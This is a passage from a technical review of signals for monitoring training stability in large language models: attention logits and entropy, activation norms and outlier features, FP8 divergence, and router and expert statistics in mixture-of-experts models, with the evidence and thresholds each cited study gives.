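| 5,125 | Vision model with QK-Norm, *DriveZero* | Noticeable errors after conversion to 16 bits |
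| Above 10,000 | Small models at high learning rates, Wortsman and colleagues | Every run diverged |

No single value separates healthy from failing models in these results. Part of the difference may come from logits that have little effect on attention. Qwen2.5 adds a learned constant vector, called a bias, to its queries and keys. If the key bias is b, a query's score for key j is

q · (kⱼ + b) = q · kⱼ + q · b

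The second term is the same for every key, apart from the effect of position encoding, so the softmax cancels it. A large logit from this term could reduce precision without harming the attention pattern.

*DriveZero* compared its vision model's outputs in 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. The mean absolute error was 0.032 with QK-Norm, where the maximum logit was 5,125, and 0.004 with QK-Clip, where the maximum was 995. This is consistent with larger logits causing larger rounding errors, but the two versions also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

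Alarm thresholds therefore have to come from earlier runs with the same architecture and normalization. A sustained rise is also more informative than a high but stable value, as Qwen2.5's steady logits suggest.

### Low entropy in healthy heads

A head that copies a name should have low entropy. So should a head that always attends to the previous token, since its attention is concentrated on one token. If such heads develop during training, they lower the average entropy.

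Many heads also form attention sinks, meaning they put much of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever it is. Lee shows this in one head of LLaMA-3.2-1B processing 256 tokens of Dickens. The first token's logits averaged 6.1 above each row's mean, compared with 1.5 for a token's logit with itself. If the other 255 logits were equal, a lead of 6.1 would give the first token nearly two thirds of the attention.

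A common explanation for attention sinks is that a head's attention weights must add up to one even when no token is useful to it. Every later token can attend to the first one, so putting most of the weight there lets the head have almost no effect. The heads in Qwen2.5 with logits above 100 were all sink heads. To tell a sink from other kinds of concentration, a developer could log the share of attention on the first token and calculate the entropy of the remaining weights separately.

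Whether low entropy is harmful may also depend on when it appears. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Less Is More* that upper layers can specialize before the lower layers have learned stable features for them to use. Once a head puts nearly all its weight on one key, the gradient that could raise another key's weight is proportional to that tiny weight, so an early mistake can be hard to undo.

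They tested this on a GPT-style model with 270 million parameters, trained on 2.5 billion tokens. Early in training, they reduced only the learning rate of the query and key weights in the upper half of the layers, to a quarter of its normal value. They began restoring the normal rate once the lower layers put enough attention on earlier copies of the current token, but no earlier than 3% and no later than 12% of the way through training.

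Final perplexity fell from 26.80 to 26.30 on average over three runs, and the model reached the original final loss with 13% fewer tokens. Halving the whole model's learning rate instead raised perplexity to 31.42, so slower training in general cannot explain the gain. In a model with 700 million parameters, the improvement was smaller, at 0.13.

The intervention also reduced the model's early dependence on attention in its upper layers. At 3% of training, Zhu and colleagues set the queries and keys in those layers to zero, which spreads attention evenly. Perplexity rose by 82 in the ordinary model but by only 0.35 in the one with slower upper layers. Upper-layer attention became sharp at 3% of training in the ordinary model and at 20% in the other, while copying in the lower layers developed at the same time in both.

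This is strong evidence that learning too quickly in the upper query and key weights caused part of the final loss. It is weaker evidence about entropy, because the intervention changed the weights, the logits and the entropy together. Comparisons between architectures give some reason to doubt that entropy alone predicts the damage:

| Architecture | Upper-layer entropy score at 3% of training | Perplexity gain from slower upper layers |
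|---|---|---|
| GPT-style | 0.621 | 0.59 |
| GPT-style with SwiGLU gating | 0.708 | 0.11 |
| LLaMA-style with LayerNorm | 0.725 | 0.23 |
| LLaMA-style | 0.723 | 0.02 |

The two LLaMA-style models had almost the same early entropy, but one gained over ten times as much as the other. Chance could explain some of this difference, because each row comes from a single comparison and the gain had a standard deviation of about 0.08 between seeds in the three-run experiment.

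The GPT-style and LLaMA-style models differed mainly because of the gated feed-forward block, which multiplies two projections of its input, so a feature passes through strongly only if both respond to it. Zhu and colleagues found that SwiGLU, a common form of gating, reduced the upper feed-forward blocks' contribution to the residual stream by 55% at 3% of training. Since most current open models use gated blocks, they may benefit little from slowing the upper layers.

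The readings in this study would not trigger a clipping alarm. The average size of the upper logits in the GPT-style model was only about 1.3 at 3% of training. An alarm set to trigger at maxima above 100 is designed to detect runaway growth and could easily miss heads that specialize too soon.

### An untested monitor

Lee proposes a cheaper signal that needs only the keys. For a sequence of L tokens, it compares the largest squared key length with the average:

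μ = L × max |kⱼ|² ÷ Σ |kⱼ|²

The ratio is 1 if all the keys have the same length and L if only one key has nonzero length. Lee measured it in 5,888 heads of 16 finished language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The mean was 1.5, and 99.8% of heads were at or below 5, the value he suggests as a warning threshold. One head of OPT-350m reached 26. The OPT project had documented training instabilities, but a larger OPT model stayed below 6.

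These measurements show what is normal in a finished model. None of the runs was failing when it was measured, so the results can't establish even a correlation with failure, and Lee leaves a test on live training to future work. Randomly initialized models also have a ratio of about 1.5, so the ratio can look normal before a model has learned anything.

The ratio would probably miss two failures of attention. If every key in a sequence becomes ten times as long, the logits grow tenfold but μ stays the same. A head can also concentrate its attention on one token because of the direction of that token's key, even if the key is not unusually long. LLaMA-3.2-1B has a strong attention sink, yet every head measured in its family was below the threshold.

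Testing the monitor would not require a large run. A researcher could calculate the maximum logit, the entropy and μ at every step in small models without QK-Norm, at learning rates that make some of them diverge. The test would show which signal changes first and how often each raises an alarm in runs that do not diverge.

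## What do activation norms and outlier features record?

Besides the length of key vectors, developers can log the size of the residual stream and of its largest coordinates. Both can grow a great deal in a healthy run, so developers need to know what normal growth looks like before treating a rise as a warning.

### Size and concentration

The root-mean-square (RMS) norm gives the typical size of a vector's D coordinates:

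RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_D²) ÷ D)

Kurtosis measures how much a few coordinates dominate the rest:

kurt(x) = mean of x⁴ ÷ (mean of x²)²

Kurtosis is about 3 for normally distributed values and reaches its maximum, D, when only one of the D coordinates is nonzero. A simpler measure of how much one coordinate dominates is the largest absolute value divided by the median absolute value.

Take the vector (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 10). Its squares add up to 107, so their mean is 13.4 and the RMS norm is 3.7. The fourth powers have a mean of 1,251, and dividing by 13.4² gives a kurtosis of 7.0. The ratio of the largest value to the median is 10. Small changes to this vector make the three measures disagree:

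| Vector | RMS norm | Kurtosis | Maximum ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 10) | 3.7 | 7.0 | 10 |
| The same, with 100 in place of 10 | 35.4 | 8.0 | 100 |
| The same, with every value ten times as large | 36.6 | 7.0 | 10 |
| The same, with a second 10 in place of the last 1 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 10 |

It is hard to tell from the RMS norm whether one coordinate has become very large or the whole vector has grown. Kurtosis barely changes when a dominant coordinate grows further, and it falls when a second outlier appears alongside the first.

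Textbook kurtosis first subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Hernández-Cano, Garbaya and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, skip this step because the software doesn't shift values before it converts them to FP8, an 8-bit number format. The formula in their paper divides by the variance of the squares, which would make the result fall as an outlier grew, but their description of the measure fits the formula above.

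A layer's activations form a table with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate. An outlier feature is a whole column of large values, while a massive activation is a single cell, so it describes only one token. By a common rule of thumb, a value is massive if it is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the layer's median.

Averaging kurtosis over tokens can hide massive activations. If activation vectors have 4,096 coordinates, a token with a massive activation can reach a kurtosis near 4,096. But if the other 4,095 tokens in the sequence have a kurtosis of 3, the average is only about 4. An outlier feature raises the kurtosis of every token, so averaging doesn't dilute its effect.

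### Why norms grow in a healthy run

Every layer adds its output to the residual stream. If the embedding and 32 layers each contribute an unrelated vector with an RMS norm of 1, the sum has an RMS norm of about √33, or 5.7. If all the contributions point the same way, the norm is 33. Later layers need larger outputs to have the same relative effect because the stream they add to already has a large norm.

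The norm can grow over training as well, because normalization removes scale from what later layers receive. Suppose someone multiplied the embedding table, and every matrix whose output goes into the stream, by the same number. The stream would grow by that factor, each normalization step would cancel it, and the model's predictions would stay the same. The loss is therefore flat in this direction. If w is the vector of all these weights, the gradient g is perpendicular to it, and a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η makes w longer:

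|w′|² = |w|² + η² |g|²

If each step is perpendicular to w and 1% as long as w was at the start, 10,000 steps lengthen w by 41%. Weight decay counteracts this growth, and AdamW's updates are not exactly perpendicular to w, so the real rate differs from run to run. Marin's output matrix, by contrast, comes after the last normalization, so nothing cancels its growth, and that growth could damage the loss.

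### A regular curve for massive activations

Massive activations also develop in healthy runs. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) tracked them in nine Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers divided the largest value in the residual stream after each layer by the median, and averaged this ratio over ten text sequences, at 37 or more checkpoints per model.

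No model had massive activations at the start. By the end, the highest ratio was 83 in the smallest model, 2,350 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3,200 in the largest. In the first few and last few layers, the ratio typically peaked within 60,000 steps and then declined. In the middle layers, it was still rising slowly when training ended at step 143,000.

One formula with five parameters fits both shapes:

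f(t) = A e^(−λx) ln x + K, where x = γt + t₀

Here t is the training step, A sets the height, λ the rate of decay, γ the time scale, t₀ the offset and K the level that the curve eventually approaches. The formula explained 98.4% of the variation on average across 188 layers, which shows that the curves are smooth. But the researchers fitted it to finished runs and did not test whether the first part of a curve predicts the rest.

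They then tried to predict the parameters from a model's architecture, such as its width, its number of attention heads and the position of the layer. On layers held out for testing, the best method for each parameter explained 85% of the variation in K and 66% in λ, but only 48% in A, 45% in t₀ and 6% in γ. The time of the peak depends directly on γ:

t_peak = (x* − t₀) ÷ γ, where x* ln x* = 1/λ

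Halving γ doubles the time to the peak. The abstract describes the accuracy for emergence timing as moderate, which overstates it. Architecture predicted the level a layer would approach fairly well, but it barely predicted the time scale.

Even the result for K may be optimistic. The test set held only about 38 layers, and a random split would put layers from the same model in both the training and test sets. Holding out a whole model would be a harder test. For a layer whose curve is still rising at the end of training, K is also extrapolated beyond the observed data.

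A fixed alarm at a ratio of 1,000 would have gone off in healthy Pythia models. As with attention logits, the threshold has to come from comparable readings, such as the layer's own earlier curve or the same layer in a previous run. Massive activations also act as constants that later layers of the finished model rely on. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing them could break a model, but replacing them with their average values could preserve its function. The appearance of massive activations is therefore better classed as a developmental change than as a fault.

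### What produces outlier features

Outlier features first interested researchers because they make a trained model hard to compress. Simple 8-bit compression rounds each value to one of about 255 evenly spaced levels, which cover a range set by the largest absolute value. If that value is 3, neighbouring levels are 0.024 apart. An outlier of 127 widens the gap to 1, and every value between −0.5 and 0.5 rounds to zero. Dettmers and colleagues (2022) avoided this by keeping the outlier coordinates in a more precise format.

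Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) later investigated why the outliers exist. In *From Attention to Activation*, they trained small GPT-2 models and changed one possible cause at a time. Outliers persisted without biases, and they also persisted when the normalization layers had one shared gain instead of a separate gain for each coordinate. Changing the optimizer had a large effect. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, the basis of AdamW, and 70 with RMSProp, which also rescales each gradient entry separately. With plain gradient descent it was about 3, the value for a normal distribution.

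Plain gradient descent learned more slowly and ended with the worst perplexity, so it isn't a practical remedy. Kaul and colleagues instead rotated the gradients before Adam computed its running averages, so that no coordinate of the network lined up with a coordinate of the optimizer. Together with a softmax that lets a head attend to nothing, this reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1. Compression to 4 bits then raised perplexity by 0.3 instead of 3,565. They report no loss in performance before compression. The modified softmax by itself removed attention sinks but left the outlier features, so sinks and outlier features need separate explanations.

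*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) seems to contradict part of this, because it traces outlier coordinates to the learned gains in the normalization layers. In LLaMA-13B, the number of these coordinates rose sharply after normalization, and fixing the gains reduced it. But Kaul and colleagues measured the residual stream itself, before the gains are applied. The optimizer may produce outliers in the stream, while the gains produce more in the inputs to each block. A log should record whether its readings come from before or after normalization.

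### Outliers that broke training after 200 billion tokens

Outliers may do no harm in ordinary 16-bit training, but they can make an FP8 run diverge, and the problem may take a very long time to appear. Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the Llama 2 architecture, once in bfloat16 (BF16) and once in FP8. The two loss curves matched for about 200 billion tokens, twice the length of the longest earlier FP8 experiments, before the FP8 run diverged.

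The largest activations were stable early in training, but sporadic spikes appeared after 200 billion tokens. Such spikes are a particular problem for delayed scaling, a method that saves time by choosing the scale for each conversion to FP8 from the maxima of previous steps. The largest number in the FP8 format for activations is 448, so if the recent maximum is 10, the software multiplies every value by 44.8. A value of 100 would then become 4,480, which is too large for the format.

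Fishman and colleagues traced the spikes to SwiGLU gating. With weight vectors w₁ and w₂ and an input x, each channel computes

SwiGLU(x) = (x · w₁) (x · w₂) σ(x · w₂)

The function σ rises from 0 to 1 and is close to 1 when x · w₂ is large. If w₁ and w₂ are the same vector and x · w₂ is 20, the output is about 400. If w₁ and w₂ have the same length but random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and x points along w₂ with x · w₂ still 20, then x · w₁ is typically about 0.3 and the output is about 6.

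They argue that training with weight decay pushes the two vectors into alignment. Weight decay penalizes their lengths, and the cheapest way to get a large output for a given input is to point both vectors along it. More formally, suppose training has settled and σ is nearly flat for every input. Setting the gradients to zero then gives

w₁ = A w₂ and w₂ = A w₁

where A is a symmetric matrix built from the inputs and the gradients of the loss. It follows that w₁ = A²w₁, from which Fishman and colleagues conclude that w₁ equals either w₂ or −w₂.

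The last step has a gap. If A has both 1 and −1 as eigenvalues, there are vectors a and b with Aa = a and Ab = −b. Then w₁ = a + b and w₂ = a − b also solve the equations, and they need not be parallel. The argument therefore shows only that alignment is a possible end point, and the evidence that it happens has to come from the measurements.

Those measurements are fairly strong evidence for the theory. In a channel that produced outliers, the correlation between the two weight vectors was low at first and rose steeply between 125 and 210 billion tokens, while both vectors grew longer. Another channel developed a strong negative correlation, as the theory allows. The assumption about σ also held reasonably well, since for about 96.5% of tokens in one batch, |x · w₂| in an outlier channel was above 2.7, where the slope of σ is below 0.06.

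The best evidence is that training no longer diverged when the researchers kept only the SwiGLU output in BF16 and still converted the other values to FP8. The failure therefore came from converting the SwiGLU output. The BF16 run had not diverged either, so the outliers made training diverge only in combination with FP8.

The remedy, Smooth-SwiGLU, gives each channel its own scale. It multiplies channel i by sᵢ before converting the values to FP8 and divides by sᵢ after the next matrix multiplication. Apart from rounding, this leaves the function unchanged, and the scales can be merged into the weights after training.

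| Configuration | Speed compared with BF16 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 throughout | +37% | Diverges |
| FP8, SwiGLU output in BF16 | +27% | Converges |
| FP8 with Smooth-SwiGLU | +34% | Converges |

Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion, was 68.4% with Smooth-SwiGLU and 68.3% in BF16, and results on other tests were similarly close. Smooth-SwiGLU stops a spike in one channel from determining the scale for all the others, but it doesn't prevent the outliers themselves.

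### Later evidence on the cause

*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), a study of training in a 4-bit format, also found that the two sets of SwiGLU weights align, but the alignment increased steadily throughout training instead of rising steeply late. The results may differ because Fishman and colleagues chose to plot a channel they knew was an outlier.

*Apertus* (2025) describes another late failure in FP8, in the training of an open 8-billion-parameter model. The team switched to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens. Training ran 26% faster, and the loss immediately rose by about 0.01. After 300 billion more tokens the loss rose substantially, and the team went back to the earlier state. This confirms that an FP8 run can look stable for hundreds of billions of tokens before it fails, but the team did not trace the failure to SwiGLU.

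Hernández-Cano and colleagues dispute that SwiGLU's quadratic growth is the whole explanation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 420 billion tokens in FP8 using xIELU, an activation function that also grows quadratically. It has no gate, so it behaves from the start much like a SwiGLU channel whose weights have already aligned. Training stayed smooth, and kurtosis was orders of magnitude lower than in a Llama-style model. Their design also normalizes each block's output instead of its input, which probably kept large values from accumulating in the residual stream. Quadratic growth seems to amplify outliers, which other parts of the architecture either contain or pass on.

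### Can a model do without outliers?

Models designed from the start to have small outliers generally perform about as well as others. Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared a standard 1.5-billion-parameter model in BF16 with three versions of a low-outlier design trained in FP8. The standard model averaged 46.1% over nine tasks. The low-outlier versions averaged 47.1%, 46.0% and, for the fastest, 44.9%, with an error of about 0.3 points. *PowLU* (2026) reports that an activation function that grows more slowly than SwiGLU reduced outliers and performed competitively in models with 7.9 and 124 billion parameters.

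Suppressing outliers is riskier in a network that already uses them. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) found that clipping the residual stream hurt both stability and performance, and argues that outliers help to control the scale of everything else. For example, if the last value of the short vector from earlier were −1, its RMS norm would be 1 and normalization would leave the other coordinates unchanged. When the last value is 10, normalization shrinks them to 0.27. A network can therefore shrink a token's other coordinates by raising a single one. Clipping at a different point may be safer. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports negligible harm from clipping activations inside experts, where normal values rarely reach the threshold.

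*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) compared training with a bounded gate to capping the gate after training, in models with 9 and 30 million parameters. Models trained with a bounded gate from the start came close to SwiGLU's performance, but capping the gate of a trained SwiGLU model raised the loss for all three seeds at both sizes. The SwiGLU models had come to depend on large gate values that they hadn't needed at the outset. All of these models are tiny, so the result needs repeating in larger ones.

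Developers can also keep the outliers and limit their effect on precision. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, describes FP8 training with a separate scale for each block of 128 activations, so an outlier could reduce the precision of at most 127 others. A monitor tracked a risk coefficient for every operation in every layer. Over 900 billion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of that of a BF16 run.

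### What moved before a failure

Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe a run in which kurtosis changed well before the loss. The run used FP8 for attention as well, and the kurtosis of the queries, keys and values departed from its usual slow growth at about 3 billion tokens. The gradient norm began to spike consistently at 12 billion, and the loss had clearly diverged by 15 billion. That is a long warning, but it comes from one failed run, and the researchers identified the departure afterwards by comparing the run with a successful one.

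The timing of such failures also depends on the model's size and the learning-rate schedule. Llama-style models with 390 million, 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters diverged after 0.7, 1.1 and 6.6 billion tokens, respectively, so a large model can appear stable in a short test and still diverge later. Another design did not diverge until the learning rate began to decay, after the main phase of training.

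The evidence supports responding differently to different changes in activation statistics. A slow rise in the RMS norm of the residual stream is routine. A large ratio of maximum to median activation is predictable in many architectures, although the timing of its peak has not yet been predicted from architecture. Kurtosis departing from its established trend and gate weights aligning as their norms grew each preceded failures, but only in low-precision runs.

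Alignment would be easy to monitor because computing it requires only the weights. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has 32 layers with 11,008 SwiGLU channels each, which gives 352,256 pairs of weight vectors. Among that many pairs of random vectors with 4,096 coordinates, the largest cosine would be about 0.08, so a channel at 0.5 would stand out. But the proposed mechanism doesn't depend on FP8, so cosines that high might well also appear in BF16 runs that finish normally. Logging the largest cosine in each layer of several BF16 runs would show how often that happens.

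## What do router and expert statistics show in mixture-of-experts models?

Runaway activations are harder to notice in a mixture-of-experts model because they may affect only one or two of several thousand experts. An expert can also stop contributing without any visible effect on the loss. To find such faults, developers log how the router distributes tokens and the magnitudes of each expert's weights and outputs.

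The router has one weight vector wᵢ for each expert i. For a token with the hidden vector x, it calculates a score sᵢ for every expert, which a softmax turns into a probability pᵢ:

sᵢ = wᵢ · x

The k experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the probabilities. The model in *Step 3.5 Flash* has 42 layers with 288 routed experts each. Each of these layers uses eight routed experts per token, plus a shared expert that processes every token.

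### Token counts and load balance

Routers tend to favour a few experts. *Motif 3* describes a feedback loop in which a popular expert gets more training, improves and becomes more popular still, while the others get too little gradient to catch up. Many developers counteract this with a balancing loss, which *Ban&Pick* (2025) gives as

α Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

where fᵢ is how often the router selects expert i, Pᵢ is its average routing probability and α is a small constant. With four experts and one expert per token, the sum is 0.25 if the experts share the tokens and the probability evenly, and 1 if one expert gets everything. StepFun, Motif and Yandex, a Russian technology company, also add a bias to each expert's score during selection, and adjust it according to the expert's recent load.

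Motif's software checks expert balance by dividing the token count of the least-used expert by the median count. Small samples make this ratio unreliable. If experts receive 100 tokens each on average, chance alone would put the lowest of 384 counts at about 70. Motif reduces the noise by combining counts from all the GPUs that process different data.

In Motif's run, the token counts showed that routing in the first few mixture-of-experts layers occasionally collapsed early in pretraining, even though the balancing loss there was up to 2.4 times as strong as elsewhere. The developers replaced the affected layer's router weights and biases with those of a stable neighbouring layer, and they saw no further collapses afterwards.

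A steady token count is less informative later in training. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, found that routing stabilized early in all their models, which had up to 8.5 billion parameters. One would therefore expect a steady count later on whether or not the experts are healthy.

Token counts are also a poor guide to what each expert has learned. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that similar hidden vectors go to similar experts simply because the router is a linear map. When different models answered the same question, their expert use overlapped by about 60%, no more than for entirely different questions. If code starts going to different experts, the hidden vectors may have changed without any new specialisation among the experts.

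### Similar router weights, identical decisions

Some developers log router-weight similarity, the average cosine between pairs of experts' weight vectors in the router. Two experts with the same router weights would always get the same score, so the router could not distinguish them.

Huang and colleagues show that similarity can rise without any change in routing. Suppose training adds the same vector a to every expert's router weights. Each score becomes

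(wᵢ + a) · x = wᵢ · x + a · x

Adding the same vector to every expert's router weights changes all the experts' scores for a given token by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same and the softmax cancels the shift. For example, two experts with the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which have a cosine similarity of 0.96. For a token with the vector (2, 1), the scores change from 2 and 1 to 11 and 10, but the first expert gets 73% of the probability in both cases.

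The cancellation is exact only for a softmax. Motif's router instead applies a sigmoid to each score separately, so a shift common to all the scores preserves their order but changes their ratios. Once the software adds the selection biases, the shift can also change which experts the router picks.

### Routing entropy

Huang and colleagues recommend monitoring per-token routing entropy instead. It uses the same formula as attention entropy, but sums over the probabilities of all the experts, not just the ones that process the token. With 128 experts, the maximum is 4.85 nats.

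Entropy can reveal a concentration that token counts miss. Suppose four experts receive equal numbers of tokens, but each token gives 97% of its probability to one expert and 1% to each of the others. The load is perfectly balanced, yet the entropy is 0.17 nats out of a possible 1.39. The balancing loss cannot correct this, because its gradient with respect to an expert's score is proportional to

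pᵢ (fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ fⱼ)

which is zero when all the loads are equal. In a layer that uses six experts per token, five of them would then contribute very little.

To see what drives entropy down, Huang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters, 28 layers and 128 experts per layer, six of which process each token. They tried five learning rates between 0.00005 and 0.05. Without a balancing loss, higher rates made entropy fall earlier and further, and it stayed lower. With a balancing loss, it recovered in several runs:

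| Learning rate | Sequences per batch | Entropy with balancing loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 384 or 96 | Recovers |
| 0.001 | 24 | Stays reduced for longer |
| 0.01 | 384 | Falls early, then recovers |
| 0.01 | 96 or 24 | Falls much lower later in training |
| 0.05 | 384 | Falls early and stays low |

Their explanation concerns the gap between the leading expert's score and a competitor's. The variance of the random part of each change in this gap is proportional to η²/B, where η is the learning rate and B the batch size. Cutting the batch from 384 sequences to 24 makes the typical random change four times as large, and raising the learning rate tenfold makes it ten times as large. If the gap happens to widen and training then favours the leader, the concentration can persist.

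The analysis assumes plain gradient descent and covers a single step, so it cannot predict when a run will collapse. The batch comparison is also confounded by the amount of training text. At any given step, a run with 24 sequences per batch has seen only a sixteenth as much text as one with 384, which could account for some of the difference in entropy.

The signal seems specific to the router. At the two lowest learning rates, adding the balancing loss changed the entropy curve by about 16% but changed an attention measurement by less than 2%.

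It's less clear what level of entropy is harmful. Huang and colleagues also compared finished open models on 64 prompts:

| Model | Router-weight similarity | Entropy as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.00 | 94% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.51 | 94% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.16 | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash preview | 0.18 | 49% |

The first two models have the same relative entropy, although their similarities differ greatly. In the DeepSeek model, entropy falls steeply with depth, and the researchers do not know whether this is a feature of the design or a by-product of training. They applied a softmax to every model's scores, which may not match how each router works. An alarm set at half the maximum entropy would flag the DeepSeek model, and one set off by any brief dip would flag runs that later recovered. A sustained fall in entropy relative to a comparable run is therefore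 better evidence of a fault.

A stuck router may also be hard to repair by training because, as in attention, the gradients almost vanish once one expert has nearly all the probability. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing in Visual Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a study of image-generation models, reports that raising the balancing coefficient from 0.01 to 0.08 changed the expert distribution in stuck layers by less than 0.05%. Motif's developers replaced the router weights directly, so their repair didn't depend on these gradients.

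### Experts that die while still receiving tokens

An expert can die even while the router keeps sending it tokens. In earlier work, StepFun found experts whose activations vanished and whose weight norms stagnated or shrank while the distribution of tokens remained stable. *Step 3.5 Flash* links this to two design choices. First, if the shared expert's output is too large, it can suppress the contribution of the routed experts. Small models may learn the right proportion, but large ones do so less reliably, so StepFun recommends an explicit scaling factor. Second, forcing the load to balance within every microbatch can make experts compete too much to specialize. StepFun prefers to balance the load over the whole batch or to use selection biases.

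The report recommends monitoring the minimum-to-median ratio of both activation norms and weight norms to catch such experts. It gives no curves for the dead experts, so we cannot tell how much warning the ratio would have given.

Motif's developers apply the same ratio to the norm of each expert's output matrix, the last one before its result enters the residual stream. This measure is particularly good in their model because the activation function normalizes the matrix's inputs. In a model with SwiGLU, where those inputs can vary much more, a normal weight norm is weaker evidence of a normal output. The software also subtracts the shared expert's output from the layer's total and divides the size of the remainder by the size of the shared output. A ratio near zero means that the shared expert produces nearly all of the layer's output.

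### Experts that blow up while the loss stays the same

StepFun observed the opposite fault during the main phase of training, as experts became more specialized. In the deeper layers, the output norms of one or two experts per layer grew rapidly while the rest remained normal. The largest norm stayed stable in layer 38 of 45, but in layer 45 it exploded while the median barely moved.

The developers compared three versions of the run. One had no clipping. In another, they rescaled an expert's weight matrix W whenever its largest output exceeded a threshold τ:

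W ← W · τ ÷ max |Wx|

In the third, they capped individual activation values inside the experts, just before the output matrix. The training losses were indistinguishable. Weight clipping only delayed the explosion, but activation clipping kept the largest norms bounded in every layer.

This is good evidence that a large change inside the network can fail to show up in the loss, and that activation clipping prevents such a change. The evidence against weight clipping is weaker, because the developers clipped the weights of saved checkpoints, whereas QK-Clip clips weights after every update. The comparison also doesn't show that the exploding experts had already made the model worse. StepFun was concerned that these experts increased the risk of numerical overflow and later instability.

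### From a common word pair to a runaway expert

To find the cause, the developers looked at which tokens produced the largest activations. Punctuation and special tokens often produced large but stable values, especially in early layers, and the developers did not consider these a fault. The extreme values came from the first token of certain very common pairs, such as "according" in "according to" (an invented example).

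With enough small experts, one of them can specialize in such a pair without violating the load balance. Its task is then to make the second token as likely as possible, and the final normalization offers an easy way to do this. If the expert's output has length c and direction u, and everything else in the residual stream adds up to h, the final vector is

RMSNorm(c u + h)

As c grows, RMSNorm(h + cu) approaches RMSNorm(u), so the expert alone determines the prediction. For example, if h has length 10 and is perpendicular to the unit vector u, the cosine between h + cu and u is 0.71 at c = 10 and 0.995 at c = 100. Because the prediction is usually right, the growth in c doesn't raise the loss.

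SwiGLU can produce the large output from inputs of ordinary size. It multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and StepFun found that in the runaway experts neither vector was unusually long, but their product was, because both had concentrated on the same few coordinates. Suppose each vector has 100 coordinates and a length of 10. If every coordinate is 1, the product also has a length of 10. If each vector has only one nonzero coordinate, in the same position, the product has a length of 100. This may partly explain why weight clipping worked poorly, since the outputs of the two matrices that produce these vectors looked normal. Fishman and colleagues had described a related alignment, but between the two weight vectors of a single channel.

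StepFun argues that Muon speeds up the growth. An expert that serves one word pair gets gradients that keep pointing in nearly the same few directions. Over 10,000 steps, equal-sized updates in one direction add up to 10,000 times a single update, while updates in random directions typically add up to about 100 times. The final normalization shrinks the gradient as the output grows. Adam can respond to very small gradients with smaller updates, but Muon discards the gradient's size, so the growth continues.

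One experiment directly supports the word-pair explanation. When the developers gave a runaway expert its own router vector as input, the prediction from its output alone matched both the real distribution of next tokens and the whole network's prediction. They argue for Muon's role but don't compare it with Adam. Motif and Yandex also used Muon and encountered large expert outputs, which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't separate the optimizer's effect from the architecture's.

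### A penalty that prevented a loss spike

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a preliminary run at Yandex in which the outputs of the experts' final matrices grew rapidly and the loss spiked. Smaller models had not shown the problem. It did appear in a model with fewer layers that kept the original width and number of active experts per token, so the failure did not require the original depth.

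The developers first suspected the router. They added a z-loss on its scores, then replaced the balancing loss with selection biases, but neither stopped the instability. Hard clipping inside SwiGLU reduced benchmark scores. StepFun reported negligible harm from its own clipping, so the effect may depend on where the clipping is applied and how tight the limit is. A learned gate after normalization, combined with a change to the residual connections, stabilized the activations but slowed training by about 5%.

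What worked without this cost was a z-loss on the outputs of the mixture-of-experts layers. For a token whose output has the coordinates xⱼ, the penalty is proportional to

(ln Σ exp(xⱼ))²

If the output has 2,048 coordinates, all zero, the expression equals 58. Raising one coordinate to 100 increases the expression to 10,000, but lowering that coordinate to −100 leaves it at about 58. The penalty therefore restrains large positive values and affects negative ones only indirectly. It limited the growth of the outputs and prevented the spike, with no observed loss in benchmark performance.

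The failure of the router changes and the success of a penalty on the outputs are fairly strong evidence that output growth was part of the cause. They don't show how early an alarm on output growth would have warned of the spike, because the report says only that the two occurred together.

Motif's penalty on extreme outputs instead applies to values of either sign, but only when their magnitude exceeds 128, or 1,024 in the final layer.

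### Where to set an alarm

*Motif 3* gives the most detailed set of numerical cut-offs:

| Signal | Healthy | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per expert, minimum ÷ median | Above 0.7 | Below 0.3 |
| Norm of output weights, minimum ÷ median | Above 0.8 | Below 0.5 |
| Size of routed output ÷ shared output | Above about 0.3 | Near 0 |
| Highest cosine between two experts' average outputs | Below 0.5 | Above 0.8 |
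| Largest output value ÷ RMS | No figure given | Above about 10 |

These are one team's rules of thumb, and the report doesn't give the number of failures each cut-off caught or its false-alarm rate. The last cut-off seems especially likely to give false alarms, given how large massive activations can become in normal training. The weight-norm cut-offs may also need adjusting for a model with a different activation function.

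StepFun's ratio of maximum to median is a better-supported signal, because it distinguished the stable version of a run from the unstable ones when the loss could not. But StepFun gives no alarm threshold for it, Huang and colleagues give none for routing entropy, and Yandex tested a remedy instead of an alarm.

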